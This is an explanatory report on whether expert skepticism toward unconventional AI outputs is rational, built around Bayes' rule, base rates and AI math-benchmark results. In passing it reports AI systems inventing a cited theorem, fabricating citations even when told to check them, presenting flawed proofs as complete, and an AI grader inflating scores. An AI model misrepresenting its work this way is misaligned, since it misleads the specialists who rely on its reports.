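# Whether expert skepticism toward unconventional AI outputs is rationally justified

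## The question, the terms and Bayes' rule

Expert skepticism toward unconventional AI outputs is the habit of rejecting an AI system's work because it does not look like correct work in the field, before anyone has found a mistake in it. AI systems now write mathematical proofs, suggest diagnoses and report software flaws, and specialists often have to decide what to do with the results without time to examine them fully. Whether the habit is rational is partly a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly one for decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. An expert needs to know how likely a strange output is to be correct and how serious the consequences of misjudging it would be.

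### Two proofs from one test

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty specialists refereed the answers. Two of those answers show that strange outputs can turn out very differently.

Problem 5 concerned a stochastic partial differential equation, which describes something like the temperature along a rod under constant random jostling. The equation includes a push that acts only where the solution equals zero and is infinitely concentrated there. The question was whether the system can have more than one statistical equilibrium. The human authors took four to five weeks to show that it cannot, by studying how solutions behave as time goes to infinity. Submission 5A, from a system built by a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University,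 reached the same answer another way. Its first lemma uses a recent tool for adding up many small random increments to bound the push's total effect. With that bound, the push counts as a small disturbance of a much simpler equation. Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without such a push, then gives the result, along with an intermediate statement somewhat stronger than the humans'. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, though they complained about undefined notation.

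In Problem 4, the geometer Larry Guth asked for limits on when one four-dimensional box can map onto another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. Submission 4C came from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model that also did most of the work inside the ETH–Aarhus system. It contains a short deduction of the answer from a "Quoted Theorem", which it attributes to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The deduction is trivial because the quoted theorem is essentially the problem itself, and Guth's paper contains no such statement.

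The referees could not rely on any system's reputation, because the organizers had replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. For 5A they had a complete argument that they could follow from beginning to end, since only one lemma contained anything new and the other steps were classical. For 4C they had a reference exact enough to look up, and all three noticed that it did not exist. An invented citation was also no great surprise. Castelvecchi (2026) noted in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the models tended to invent citations even when explicitly told to check their references.

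ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also answered Problem 5 with what it presented as a complete and unconditional proof. The proof depends on a published result that holds "almost everywhere", meaning with exceptions too rare to affect the probabilities, but applies it as though it held everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lies in that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. Problem 5 therefore received two finished-looking proofs of the same true statement, only one of which was valid.

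### Three kinds of unconventional output

In this report, an AI output is *unconventional* if a competent specialist would not have produced it and it conflicts with what the specialist expects correct work to look like. Submissions 5A and 4C both qualify. No geometer would answer Guth's question by citing Guth's own paper for the answer, because Guth would be unlikely to ask a question his paper had already answered. The conflict can lie in different parts of an output, and it matters which part.

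Sometimes the specialist would accept the conclusion and only the method is unfamiliar, as with Submission 5A. An unfamiliar method is not necessarily a deep one. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid describes a case in which an AI system carried out a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

When a conclusion is surprising, the specialist doubts the result itself, regardless of how it was reached. Problem 7 asked whether a certain geometric object always shrinks to a point. The people who posed it had hoped so. They spent two or three hours failing to prove a step in that direction, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately, "much to their disappointment". All four AI systems also found correct counterexamples. On Problem 1, one submission reached a surprising conclusion that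 was wrong. It argued that no structure of the required kind exists, although the people who posed the problem had already built one. In medicine, a surprising conclusion might be the diagnosis of a disease that almost never strikes people of the patient's age.

The third possibility is that the output breaches a known constraint, meaning it contradicts something the field has already established. Submission 4D, another attempt at Guth's problem, includes two inequalities on its first page. A referee observed that if both boxes grow by a factor *c*, one side of each inequality grows by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵. Such an inequality may hold at one size but must fail at another, so both are false.

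A breach is the most damning of these conflicts, provided that the constraint is real. But specialists also hold many working beliefs that feel like constraints and only summarize what has failed so far. Before the test, a co-author of Problem 5 stated on record that several classical methods, including an argument based on Girsanov's theorem, were out of reach because the awkward push was too irregular. That was a sensible judgment about the usual ways of applying those methods. Submission 5A uses Girsanov's theorem anyway, after first taming the push. A reader who skimmed the submission for its tools would have seen a theorem from the list of methods that don't work, and could easily have mistaken an unfamiliar method for a breach.

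### Refutation and skepticism

*Refutation* means pointing to a demonstrated error. For example, a referee refutes submission 4C by looking up Proposition 9.1 in Guth's paper and finding that it doesn't match the submission's citation. *Skepticism* here means rejecting an output without pointing to such an error.

Showing that a proof fails does not show that its conclusion is false. Guth's theorem is true, for example, although 4C fails to prove it. Submission 8A, an answer to a problem about matroids (abstract structures that generalize linear independence), relies on a "fact" for which it gives two references, but one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and worked for a long time on ways to prove it. They had still demonstrated an error, because the proof did not justify its crucial step.

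Most experts usually do not get that far. In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* listed warning signs for deciding, in ten minutes or less, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Some of the signs support refutation and others only skepticism. One is conflict with a known impossibility result. Aaronson had spent four months proving a limit on what quantum computers can do, and once or twice recovered some of that time by rejecting, unread, papers that contradicted the limit. This counts as refutation even though nobody located the faulty step, because the theorem guarantees that there is one. Another sign is that the techniques "just seem too wimpy" for the problem. Rejecting a paper on that basis is skepticism, and Aaronson called this test the slipperiest on the list but also, in many cases, the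 decisive one.

The paper that prompted the list sits close to the border. It announced a fast method for deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Someone then argued that the approach, if sound, would also prove P = NP, meaning roughly that every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Almost no specialist believes that, but nobody has disproved it. So the argument was a very strong reason for doubt and still not a refutation. (The author did retract the paper.)

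### Bayes' rule in odds form

Skepticism can be perfectly reasonable. Doubt is evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells how much that evidence should count. It is simplest in terms of odds. If four outputs of some kind are wrong for every one that is correct, the odds that such an output is wrong are 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

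posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The prior odds are the odds before anyone examines the details. They express the *prior*, the probability at that stage that the output is correct. The prior usually comes from a *base rate*, the share of outputs of that kind that turn out to be correct. The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely an expert is to doubt a wrong output than a correct one. The posterior odds are the odds the expert should accept after noticing the doubt.

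*Introduction to Bayes’ rule* teaches the same calculation with sick and healthy patients. The analogy is good because an expert's doubt works like a positive result on a medical test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, the meaning of a positive result depends on both how common the disease is and how good the test is.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 unconventional AI outputs are wrong and 20 are correct. An expert doubts three quarters of the wrong ones and one quarter of the correct ones.

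| | Expert doubts | Expert does not doubt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Correct | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The prior odds that an output is wrong are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 75% divided by 25%, or 3. Once the expert doubts an output, the odds that it is wrong are therefore 12 to 1, which leaves one chance in 13, or about 8%, that it is correct. Counting gives the same answer, since 5 of the 65 outputs the expert doubts are correct. If half of all outputs had been correct, the same expert's doubt would have left a 25% chance.

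The likelihood ratio is easy to overestimate, because people remember the wrong outputs that had a suspicious feature and forget the correct ones that had it too. Srivastava told Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, that referees had noticed an unusual "texture" in some answers, with plenty of citations for routine steps and less detail where the argument was hardest. All four answers to Problem 7 were correct, though they too were overlong on standard facts and thin on some of the less standard steps. Four answers to one problem are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but they suggest that this feature is weaker evidence of error than it seems.

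Now suppose that the expert rejects every doubted output and accepts the rest. This produces five *false rejections* (correct outputs rejected) and twenty *false acceptances* (wrong outputs accepted). An expert who became more suspicious of all outputs would accept fewer wrong ones but reject more correct ones.

A third option is to run a *check*, meaning any procedure that uses time or other resources to test an output. Aaronson's dilemma was about when to do this. He wrote that if he erred one way, he would be remembered as the reactionary who missed a genius, and if he erred the other way, he would spend his life proofreading cranks. The first error is a false rejection, while the second is excessive checking rather than a false acceptance. The point at which an expert should check an output instead of rejecting it depends on the resources a check takes and the harm each error does, as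 well as on the odds.

### Why the verdicts matter for supervising AI

Supervision of AI systems relies largely on judgments like these. An expert's verdict decides whether a hospital acts on a diagnosis or a software team patches a reported flaw. When developers train a model by rewarding the answers that graders approve, wrong verdicts discourage correct but odd-looking approaches and reward mistakes that the graders missed. Developers who hand the grading to another AI system still need human verdicts to check it against. *QEDBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of university-level proofs, uses human grades for this comparison. Measured against those grades, Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, inflated scores by up to 0.36 on average, on a scale where human graders gave the best AI prover 0.91 in discrete mathematics. If human graders undervalue strange but correct proofs, an AI judge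 that matches them perfectly will undervalue those proofs too.

### The two positions

Both sides can accept Bayes' rule. They disagree about the numbers that go into it and about which of the two errors to worry about more.

Defenders of rejection can point out that exposing a wrong output takes much more work than producing one. Scientific American described the models in the First Proof test as producing "copious amounts of garbage" alongside their successes, and Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax addresses people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, and makes the base-rate point that far more of them have been fooled than have found anything.

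An expert who cannot find the flaw in an AI output need not accept it, either. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024) that a person can know a claim is true even when every step of a contrary argument seems compelling. That person therefore also knows that the argument is misleading, and should disregard it. A review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the person can still know the claim because apparently flawless arguments for false conclusions are easy to find, so meeting one is weak evidence. A fluent AI system makes such arguments even easier to find. On this view, the specialist's sense of what correct work looks like is hard-won knowledge, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the strange output accepted.

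Opponents reply that this policy counts most heavily against the most valuable correct outputs, because an output that goes beyond what experts know will usually conflict with what they expect. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) warns that irrational skepticism can mean rejecting better judgments in favor of less reliable human reasoning. Lange also presents a "track-record" argument from the literature on human authorities, which holds that if a source reliably outperforms someone, mixing that person's own opinion back in tends to make the result less accurate. Lange does not accept full deference, and wants the AI output to count as one weighty reason among others. If the track-record argument holds, an expert's doubt about an output from a system with a better record may reflect the limits of the expert's training more than a fault in the output.

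The opponents also complain about what happens to outputs that nobody examines. Commenting on eggsyntax's post, one reader described writing to experts about a project developed with AI help and never hearing back, and warned that people with sensible ideas risk being discouraged from pursuing them. The reader guessed that the experts were swamped with similar-looking nonsense, which may well be true. But an expert who rejects outputs without looking at them never learns which were correct, and so cannot tell whether the policy is working.

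## How often unconventional AI outputs are right

The worked example in the previous section assumed that 20 of every 100 unconventional outputs are correct. Measuring the actual rate requires collecting AI outputs and checking how many are correct. This is easiest in research mathematics, where specialists can usually settle whether a proof works. Even there, recent tests have found rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the system, the problems and what is counted. These tests also combine unconventional answers with ordinary ones, so they provide evidence about the rate for unconventional outputs only indirectly.

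### Seventeen passes in 39 submissions

The test behind submissions 5A and 4C was one such measurement. Abouzaid and colleagues asked mathematicians for problems with proofs of at most eight pages. In April 2026 the contributors tried their problems on several public models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Two problems were dropped because their answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into the test, so a system would probably score lower on them than on research problems in general.

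Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. One system submitted no answer to Problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, which left 39 submissions instead of 40. Two or three referees read each submission, and each referee gave it one of four grades. "Essentially flawless" meant that any remaining complaints were about style. "Minor revisions" meant that a mathematician in the field could fix the errors reliably enough that the referee would not need to see the correction. "Major revisions" meant that a flaw would take significant work to repair, and "reject" meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. The editors combined the referees' reports into one decision on each submission and counted the top two grades as passes. Their decisions for each system were as follows.

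| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions (44%) passed. Seven of the ten problems (all but Problems 4, 8 and 10) received at least one passing answer.

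The 44% pass rate depends on where the editors drew the line. Counting only flawless proofs lowers it to 5 in 39, or 13%. Including submissions that needed major revisions, on the grounds that their strategy could be repaired, raises it to 20 in 39, or 51%. The editors also told referees to give any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", the passing grade, however bad its citations. Submission 2A passed even though it adapts parts of a published paper almost line by line without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected it immediately, though the missing citation doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

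Judging by the editors' summaries, five of the rejected submissions (2D, 4A, 5B, 5D and 9D) included an admission that the solution was only partial. A specialist who reads that admission can tell the solution is incomplete without knowing how often AI submissions are right. Excluding those five, half of the submissions (17 of 34) passed.

The 39 submissions were also not independent trials, because they covered only ten problems and relied on, in effect, two underlying models. The UCLA system runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so it is not surprising that the two passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil also runs mostly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus was the only entrant built on a different company's model, and its developers reported that a software fault had corrupted at least four of its calls to that model. Without Momus, the pass rate rises from 44% to 55% (16 of 29). The problems also varied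 widely in difficulty. All four systems solved Problem 7, and none came close to solving Problem 4.

### Problems solved and answers offered

First Proof, the project that runs these tests, tried five systems on ten new problems in its third batch in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil answered 9 correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 7. Every submission from Humanize, which is built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, contained major errors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the other two results from the organizers' table: 4 correct for MerLean, from an independent team, and 3 for Siege, supplied by Anthropic.

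Across the five systems, that makes 23 correct answers out of 50, or 46%, compared with 17 out of 40, or 43%, in the second batch. These totals understate how much two of the systems have improved since June. OpenAI's entry went from 5 problems to 7, and ProofCouncil from 6 to 9. The overall rate hardly changed because the other entrants were different, and one of them got nothing right.

Even ProofCouncil's June score is open to argument. It is 6 out of 10 if the missing answer to Problem 6 counts as a failure and 6 out of 9 if that problem is excluded. First Proof describes the October result as a gain of two problems, which implies a June score of 7. Presumably the extra one is Problem 6, which, according to the June report, ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved if the servers had worked.

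Siege declined five of the ten problems in a test that penalized wrong answers, and it got three of the other five right. It therefore solved 30% of all the problems, but 60% of the ones it answered. A mathematics department deciding whether to pay for Siege should use the 30% rate, because it needs to know how many of its problems the system would solve. A specialist judging one of Siege's proofs should start from 60%, because the declined problems produced no proofs to judge.

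The choice of denominator sets the specialist's estimate before reading the proof, so it also affects what the specialist should believe after noticing something doubtful. Suppose the doubt has a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example. If the answer started with a 30% chance of being correct, the odds that it is wrong rise from 7:3 to 7:1, which leaves a one in eight chance that it is correct. If it started at 60%, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, which leaves a one in three chance.

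The gap between the two rates can be much wider than this. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 open conjectures, most posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open, looking for those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

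A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra's 66 unsuccessful attempts all reached the spending limit without producing a proof that the checker accepted, so no specialist would have received a wrong answer from them. The 97% failure rate is therefore no reason for a mathematician to doubt either of the two accepted proofs.

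Success rates per attempt can also mislead, because they average problems a system nearly always solves with problems it never solves. Adamczewski and Bloom gave the same model further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it eventually resolved five of the conjectures. It resolved one in all six attempts, another in all four, two in one attempt out of three each, and the last in two out of four. Another 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures resolved none of them. The model therefore succeeded in 14 of roughly 200 attempts, or about 7%, but hardly any individual conjecture had a success rate near 7%.

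### Answers that somebody selected

People have already filtered most of the AI mathematics that a specialist hears about. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". When OpenAI published its answers to First Proof's first batch of problems, it explained that people had chosen some of them as the best of a few attempts. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed to its model.

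Selection can greatly increase the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them correct, and a competent mathematician passes on 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The next reader receives 16 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so two thirds are correct. A specialist who assumed that only 20% of these were correct would be far too suspicious.

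But how much a filter helps depends on who applies it. If an enthusiastic amateur forwards whatever sounds exciting, and wrong answers sound exciting as often as correct ones, the rate of correct answers stays at 20%. If wrong answers sound more exciting, as they quite possibly do when the output is a supposed solution to a famous problem, the rate falls below 20%. The specialist therefore needs to know who chose the answer and what that person was able to notice.

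The same applies outside mathematics. A laboratory that tests ten of several hundred AI-proposed hypotheses learns the success rate of the ten its staff liked best. That rate is weak evidence about the hypotheses they passed over, which probably include the strangest ones.

### What graders accept as correct

A success rate also depends on who judges success. Ansatz, a system built by Jiang and colleagues, recorded a pass on all ten problems of First Proof's second batch, including Problem 4, which no system graded by the referees had passed. For nine of the ten, another AI model checked the proofs and accepted them as complete. The tenth pass was for a partial answer to Problem 3. Several members of the same team had built the UCLA system that passed on five problems in June. Ansatz may well be better at searching for proofs, and its runs included continued searches that the official test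 did not allow. Its grader may also accept proofs that human referees would reject. Without referees, nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributes, and Jiang and colleagues warn that outcomes judged by models differ from expert validation.

The largest recent sample has the same limitation. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, one per paper, and gave them to OpenAI's models. Conjectures that the first model could not resolve went to a second, and then a third. The models offered 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer then reviewed it, and 84% of the 125 answers passed, or about 105. That is just over half of the 200 conjectures.

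Jenne and colleagues say explicitly that this is not a rate of newly solved problems, which would be remarkable for open questions. No expert checked the answers, and a model reviewing AI-generated work may make the same kinds of mistakes as the model that produced it. The conjectures also varied in difficulty. Some had probably never been seriously attempted, and others turned out to have been settled in a later paper.

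Other answers are correct but useless. One model refuted a number-theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element. Another gave a graph with one point and labeled it a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who stated these conjectures almost certainly meant to exclude such cases but didn't say so. The reviewing model classified a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as relying on loose wording of this sort. Whether these answers count as right depends on whether the grader is checking the conjecture as written or what the mathematicians wanted to know.

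Even when every proof passes a machine check, the number of successes depends on what counts as a success. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier test in which an AI system worked through 353 Erdős problem statements written in Lean and resolved nine, all with proofs that passed the checker. Those nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants, and only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved.

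*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, recommends asking separately whether a proof is valid, whether it proves the intended statement, and whether the result is new. It cites a study of AI-assisted work on Erdős problems that separated contributions involving existing literature from other kinds of progress. Asking these questions separately helps in judging strange answers. For example, an answer that refutes a conjecture with the trivial group will look odd to a specialist, whose doubt may be fully justified even though the mathematics is valid.

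### Correct and unconventional at once

An expert facing a strange output needs to know what share of unconventional answers are correct. None of these figures measures that, and almost no study reports it. To measure it, graders would have to mark every answer as conventional or unconventional before deciding whether it was right, and then publish both judgments. In practice, they tend to comment on originality when an answer succeeds and on mistakes when it fails.

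The closest evidence comes from Jenne and colleagues, who had a model sort the approved counterexamples by novelty. In the first two rounds, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning any specialist would have them on a list of things to try, and the rest were standard constructions. In the third round, which covered conjectures that had already resisted two attempts, five out of six involved a non-obvious choice. Overall, fewer than one in ten of the nearly 60 approved counterexamples was something a specialist might not have thought of.

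This figure is the share of approved answers that are unconventional. The expert wants to know the share of unconventional answers that are correct. That share can be high even when the first is tiny, because a system may rarely give unconventional answers but usually be right when it does.

First Proof's second batch allows a rough estimate of how often unconventional AI answers are right. The editors described five of the 17 passing submissions as novel or different from the human solution: 3A, 5A, 9A, 9B and 9C. The three answers to Problem 9 are doubtful cases because the referees found them a little unnatural but not alarming. A strict count would include only 3A and 5A, so between two and five unconventional answers were correct.

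The wrong unconventional outputs are harder to count. There are at most 22, the number of submissions that failed, and at least six, because the editors' summaries describe six failures that no competent specialist would have written. Submission 4C contains an invented theorem, 4D has false inequalities on its first page, and 10D uses a made-up definition. Submission 4B proves a weaker theorem than the one in the question, 8D contains sentences the referees could not parse, and 9D makes nonsensical statements.

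Based on these counts, between 8% (two correct and 22 wrong) and 45% (five correct and six wrong) of the unconventional submissions were correct. The overall pass rate of 44% is near the top of that range, which suggests that unconventional answers did somewhat worse than ordinary ones, though the numbers are too small and the sorting too rough to be sure. This fits Abouzaid and colleagues' impression that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. For example, three systems solved Problem 2 by translating an existing proof.

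The Erdős problems are a reason not to dismiss strange conclusions from AI systems. Of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved, it disproved two. One dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The conjecture is, roughly, that if all the subsets of a collection of whole numbers have different sums, the largest number must be big. GPT-6 Astra showed how to build collections whose largest number is smaller than the conjecture allows.

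The other concerns infinite networks in which every finite piece is almost two-colorable, meaning that after a few connections are removed, two colors are enough to color its points so that no connected points share a color. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colors, however few connections had to be removed. The model proved that three colors always suffice if few enough connections have to be removed. It reached this conclusion in all six attempts, using what Adamczewski and Bloom believe are three distinct arguments. An expert who trusted the received opinion would have been wrong every time. These cases can't show how often unconventional outputs are right, because the checker had already removed any wrong answers, but they do show that a result can't be refuted just by pointing out that Erdős believed otherwise.

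### Choosing a reference class

To set a prior, an expert has to choose a group of past cases, which statisticians and philosophers call a *reference class*. The examples above show how much the prior can depend on that choice. Ideally the class would contain many outputs exactly like the one in question, but no such class exists. A narrow class has too few cases to give a stable rate, while a broad one combines cases that have little in common. It is sensible to match the class to the output on four features and widen it only where the evidence suggests that the difference is small.

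An expert should first consider which system produced the output. On the same problems in October, one system got nine right and another got none. Recognizing a system's name is not enough, because the models behind it can change. ProofCouncil ran mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), on GPT-6 Astra and several other new models in October. Knowing the underlying model is not enough either. GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven problems correctly, but MerLean, which also used it, answered four. The expert should look for results from the same model with the same software around it.

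The next thing to match is the task. GPT-6 Astra was right on 70% of First Proof's problems, which mathematicians had already solved in a few pages, and on 3% of famous conjectures that had gone unsolved for decades. A proof of a technical lemma belongs with the first group. The subject should match too, if possible, and results from another profession are of little use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, receive AI-written security reports from strangers, and they could learn almost nothing about those reports from First Proof's pass rates.

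The expert then has to ask how the output was chosen. If it is the system's only attempt, the right figure is the rate per answer offered. If a colleague ran the system 20 times and sent the most convincing result, the right figure is the rate for answers selected that way, which probably nobody has measured. The expert can start from the unselected rate and adjust it by estimating how many correct and wrong answers the colleague would have let through, as in the invented example of the competent mathematician.

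The definition of error should fit how the output will be used. A mathematician who only needs a lemma to be true can count a proof with terrible citations as a success, but one who plans to publish the proof also needs adequate citations, which referees found in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions in October. Someone who wants to know whether a research program is viable may not be satisfied by a counterexample that exploits a missing word.

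Suppose a topologist receives GPT-6 Astra's first and only answer to a question from a colleague's unfinished paper. The question is like First Proof's, nobody has picked the answer from a larger set, and the topologist only cares whether the proof works. The nearest reference class is the October test, in which 7 of 10 answers were correct. With only ten cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%, and that assumes the topologist's question resembles the ten in the test.

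Small samples are especially misleading when they contain no successes. Humanize's record was 0 out of 10, but a specialist who set the prior at zero could never be persuaded by any proof from that system, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a prior of zero. A traditional remedy, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Humanize's rate then becomes 1 in 12, or about 8%, and GPT-6 Astra's becomes 8 in 12, or 67%.

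The topologist's 67% is a prior for GPT-6 Astra's answers in general, so any strangeness in the proof is further evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. A prior taken only from unconventional answers would already account for strangeness, and marking the proof down again for looking odd would count the same evidence twice.

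## The base-rate case for rejection and what rejection loses

An expert who has a prior and finds an output implausible must decide how much weight to give that doubt. A change in the base rate can reverse the right decision, even if the expert judges as well as before.

### One expert, three base rates

In another invented example, an expert reads 1,000 unconventional outputs, of which 50 (5%) are correct. The expert doubts 855 of the 950 wrong outputs (90%) and 20 of the 50 correct ones (40%). Only 20 of the 875 doubted outputs, or 2.3%, are correct, so an expert who rejects all of them is right almost every time.

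Now suppose that better systems produce the outputs, so that 50% or even 90% are correct, while the expert stays exactly as perceptive.

| Base rate | Doubted and wrong | Doubted and correct | Chance that a doubted output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 450 | 200 | 31% |
| 90% | 90 | 360 | 80% |

The likelihood ratio is 2.25 (90% divided by 40%) in every row. At a base rate of 5%, the odds that an output is wrong start at 19 to 1, and the expert's doubt raises them to about 43 to 1. At a base rate of 90%, they start at 1 to 9, and the same doubt raises them only to 1 to 4, so an expert who rejects every doubted output makes a mistake four times out of five. Above a base rate of about 69%, an output that this expert finds implausible is still more likely to be right than wrong.

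### Hume on improbable testimony

The argument for rejection at low base rates is much older than AI. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that a reasonable person should believe a report of an extraordinary event only if it would be even more surprising for the witness to be lying or mistaken. Even a good witness can therefore fail to persuade, because a report becomes weaker evidence as the event becomes more unusual.

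Hume thought a listener could reasonably reject a story without finding the flaw in it. He tells of a cardinal who visited Saragossa and met a cathedral doorkeeper with two legs. The townspeople swore that the man had lost one and regrown it by rubbing holy oil on the stump. The cardinal didn't believe them, and Hume praised him for seeing that he didn't need to trace how the deception had worked.

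In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) credits Hume with seeing that base rates matter, and illustrates the point with a test for a condition that affects one person in a million. If the test is wrong once in a thousand times, among a billion people it correctly identifies about a thousand who have the condition and wrongly flags about a million who don't.

But Millican also shows that Hume's comparison fails when a report can be false in many ways. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number of a large lottery and gets it right 99% of the time. A ticket holder who reads that her number has won should be 99% confident that it did, even though a misprint was far more likely than her winning. A misprint could show any of the other numbers, so a false report of hers is extremely rare. Millican's corrected rule compares the probability of the event with the probability of a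 false report of that specific event.

The correction matters for AI outputs. A specialist has no reason to distrust a long numerical answer merely because that number was improbable in advance, since a system that made a mistake would have been just as unlikely to produce it. A yes-or-no answer is more like the medical test, because there is only one way to be wrong. AI errors are also less random than the clerk's. A system that errs toward what the reader hopes for is like a clerk who, when in doubt, writes down the number of whoever is asking. The theorem invented in submission 4C, for example, was exactly the statement that would have solved Guth's problem.

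A larger difference between a miracle report and a proof is that Hume's witness offers only his word, while a proof contains the evidence for its own conclusion. Hume's argument applies fully to a diagnosis given without reasons, or to a proof that nobody reads. Once a referee has followed every step of submission 5A, the failure rate of similar submissions matters much less.

Hume also discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", though he was wrong, because nothing in a hot climate resembles water turning solid. But Hume added in a note that the prince had never seen water in Russia in winter, so he could not reasonably be certain what happened to it there. A specialist whose experience comes from last year's AI systems is in much the same position with a new one, and can reasonably have strong doubts about its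 unconventional outputs without being certain they are wrong.

### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the idea its most popular form in 1979: "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which has let people apply the word to anything outside the mainstream. Deming reserves it for claims that a huge body of evidence directly contradicts. The claim that a stone can hang in the air is extraordinary by this definition, but the claim that a machine could fly was only new, because watching stones fall is not evidence about objects with engines and wings.

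Deming's sense of "extraordinary" is a useful test for unconventional outputs. The false inequalities in submission 4D are extraordinary in this sense because elementary geometry rules them out. Submission 5A's use of Girsanov's theorem was new but not extraordinary, although one of the problem's authors had thought such an argument out of reach.

Deming takes the point too far, though. He argues that a thousand failed experiments don't count against a new one that differs from them in even one respect. By that standard, a mathematician who had found 95 of 100 AI proofs to be broken would have no reason to be wary of the next, since no two proofs are identical. Reference classes are useful because imperfectly similar cases still provide some evidence.

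Bayes' rule makes the maxim more precise. At a base rate of 5%, evidence must be 19 times more likely for a correct output than for a wrong one to bring the odds to even, and 361 times more likely to bring the probability to 95%. At a base rate of 50%, a ratio of 19 is enough for 95%. The strength of evidence required therefore depends on the base rate, and it falls as systems improve. Even very strong evidence doesn't have to be hard to obtain. The disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture was about as surprising as a mathematical result can be, and a computer checked every step of it.

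### Ioannidis's formula

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the medical researcher John Ioannidis applied similar reasoning to science itself. He asked what share of "positive" findings, meaning statistically significant ones, are true. Without bias, the formula is

share true = (1 − β)*R* / ((1 − β)*R* + α)

Here *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses that researchers test. A study's power, 1 − β, is the chance that it detects an effect that exists, and α is the chance that it reports an effect when none exists.

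Ioannidis's example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, when perhaps ten of the variants have one. A study with 60% power and an α of 5% finds six of the ten, along with about 5,000 false links, so only about 0.12% of its positive findings are true.

The formula is Bayes' rule again, so it also applies to AI outputs. With 1,000 outputs and a base rate of 5%, *R* is 50/950, and the expert accepts 60% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. That is 30 correct outputs and 95 wrong ones, so only 24% of the outputs the expert does not doubt are correct. Defenders of rejection could fairly conclude that at this base rate even a plausible output needs a check.

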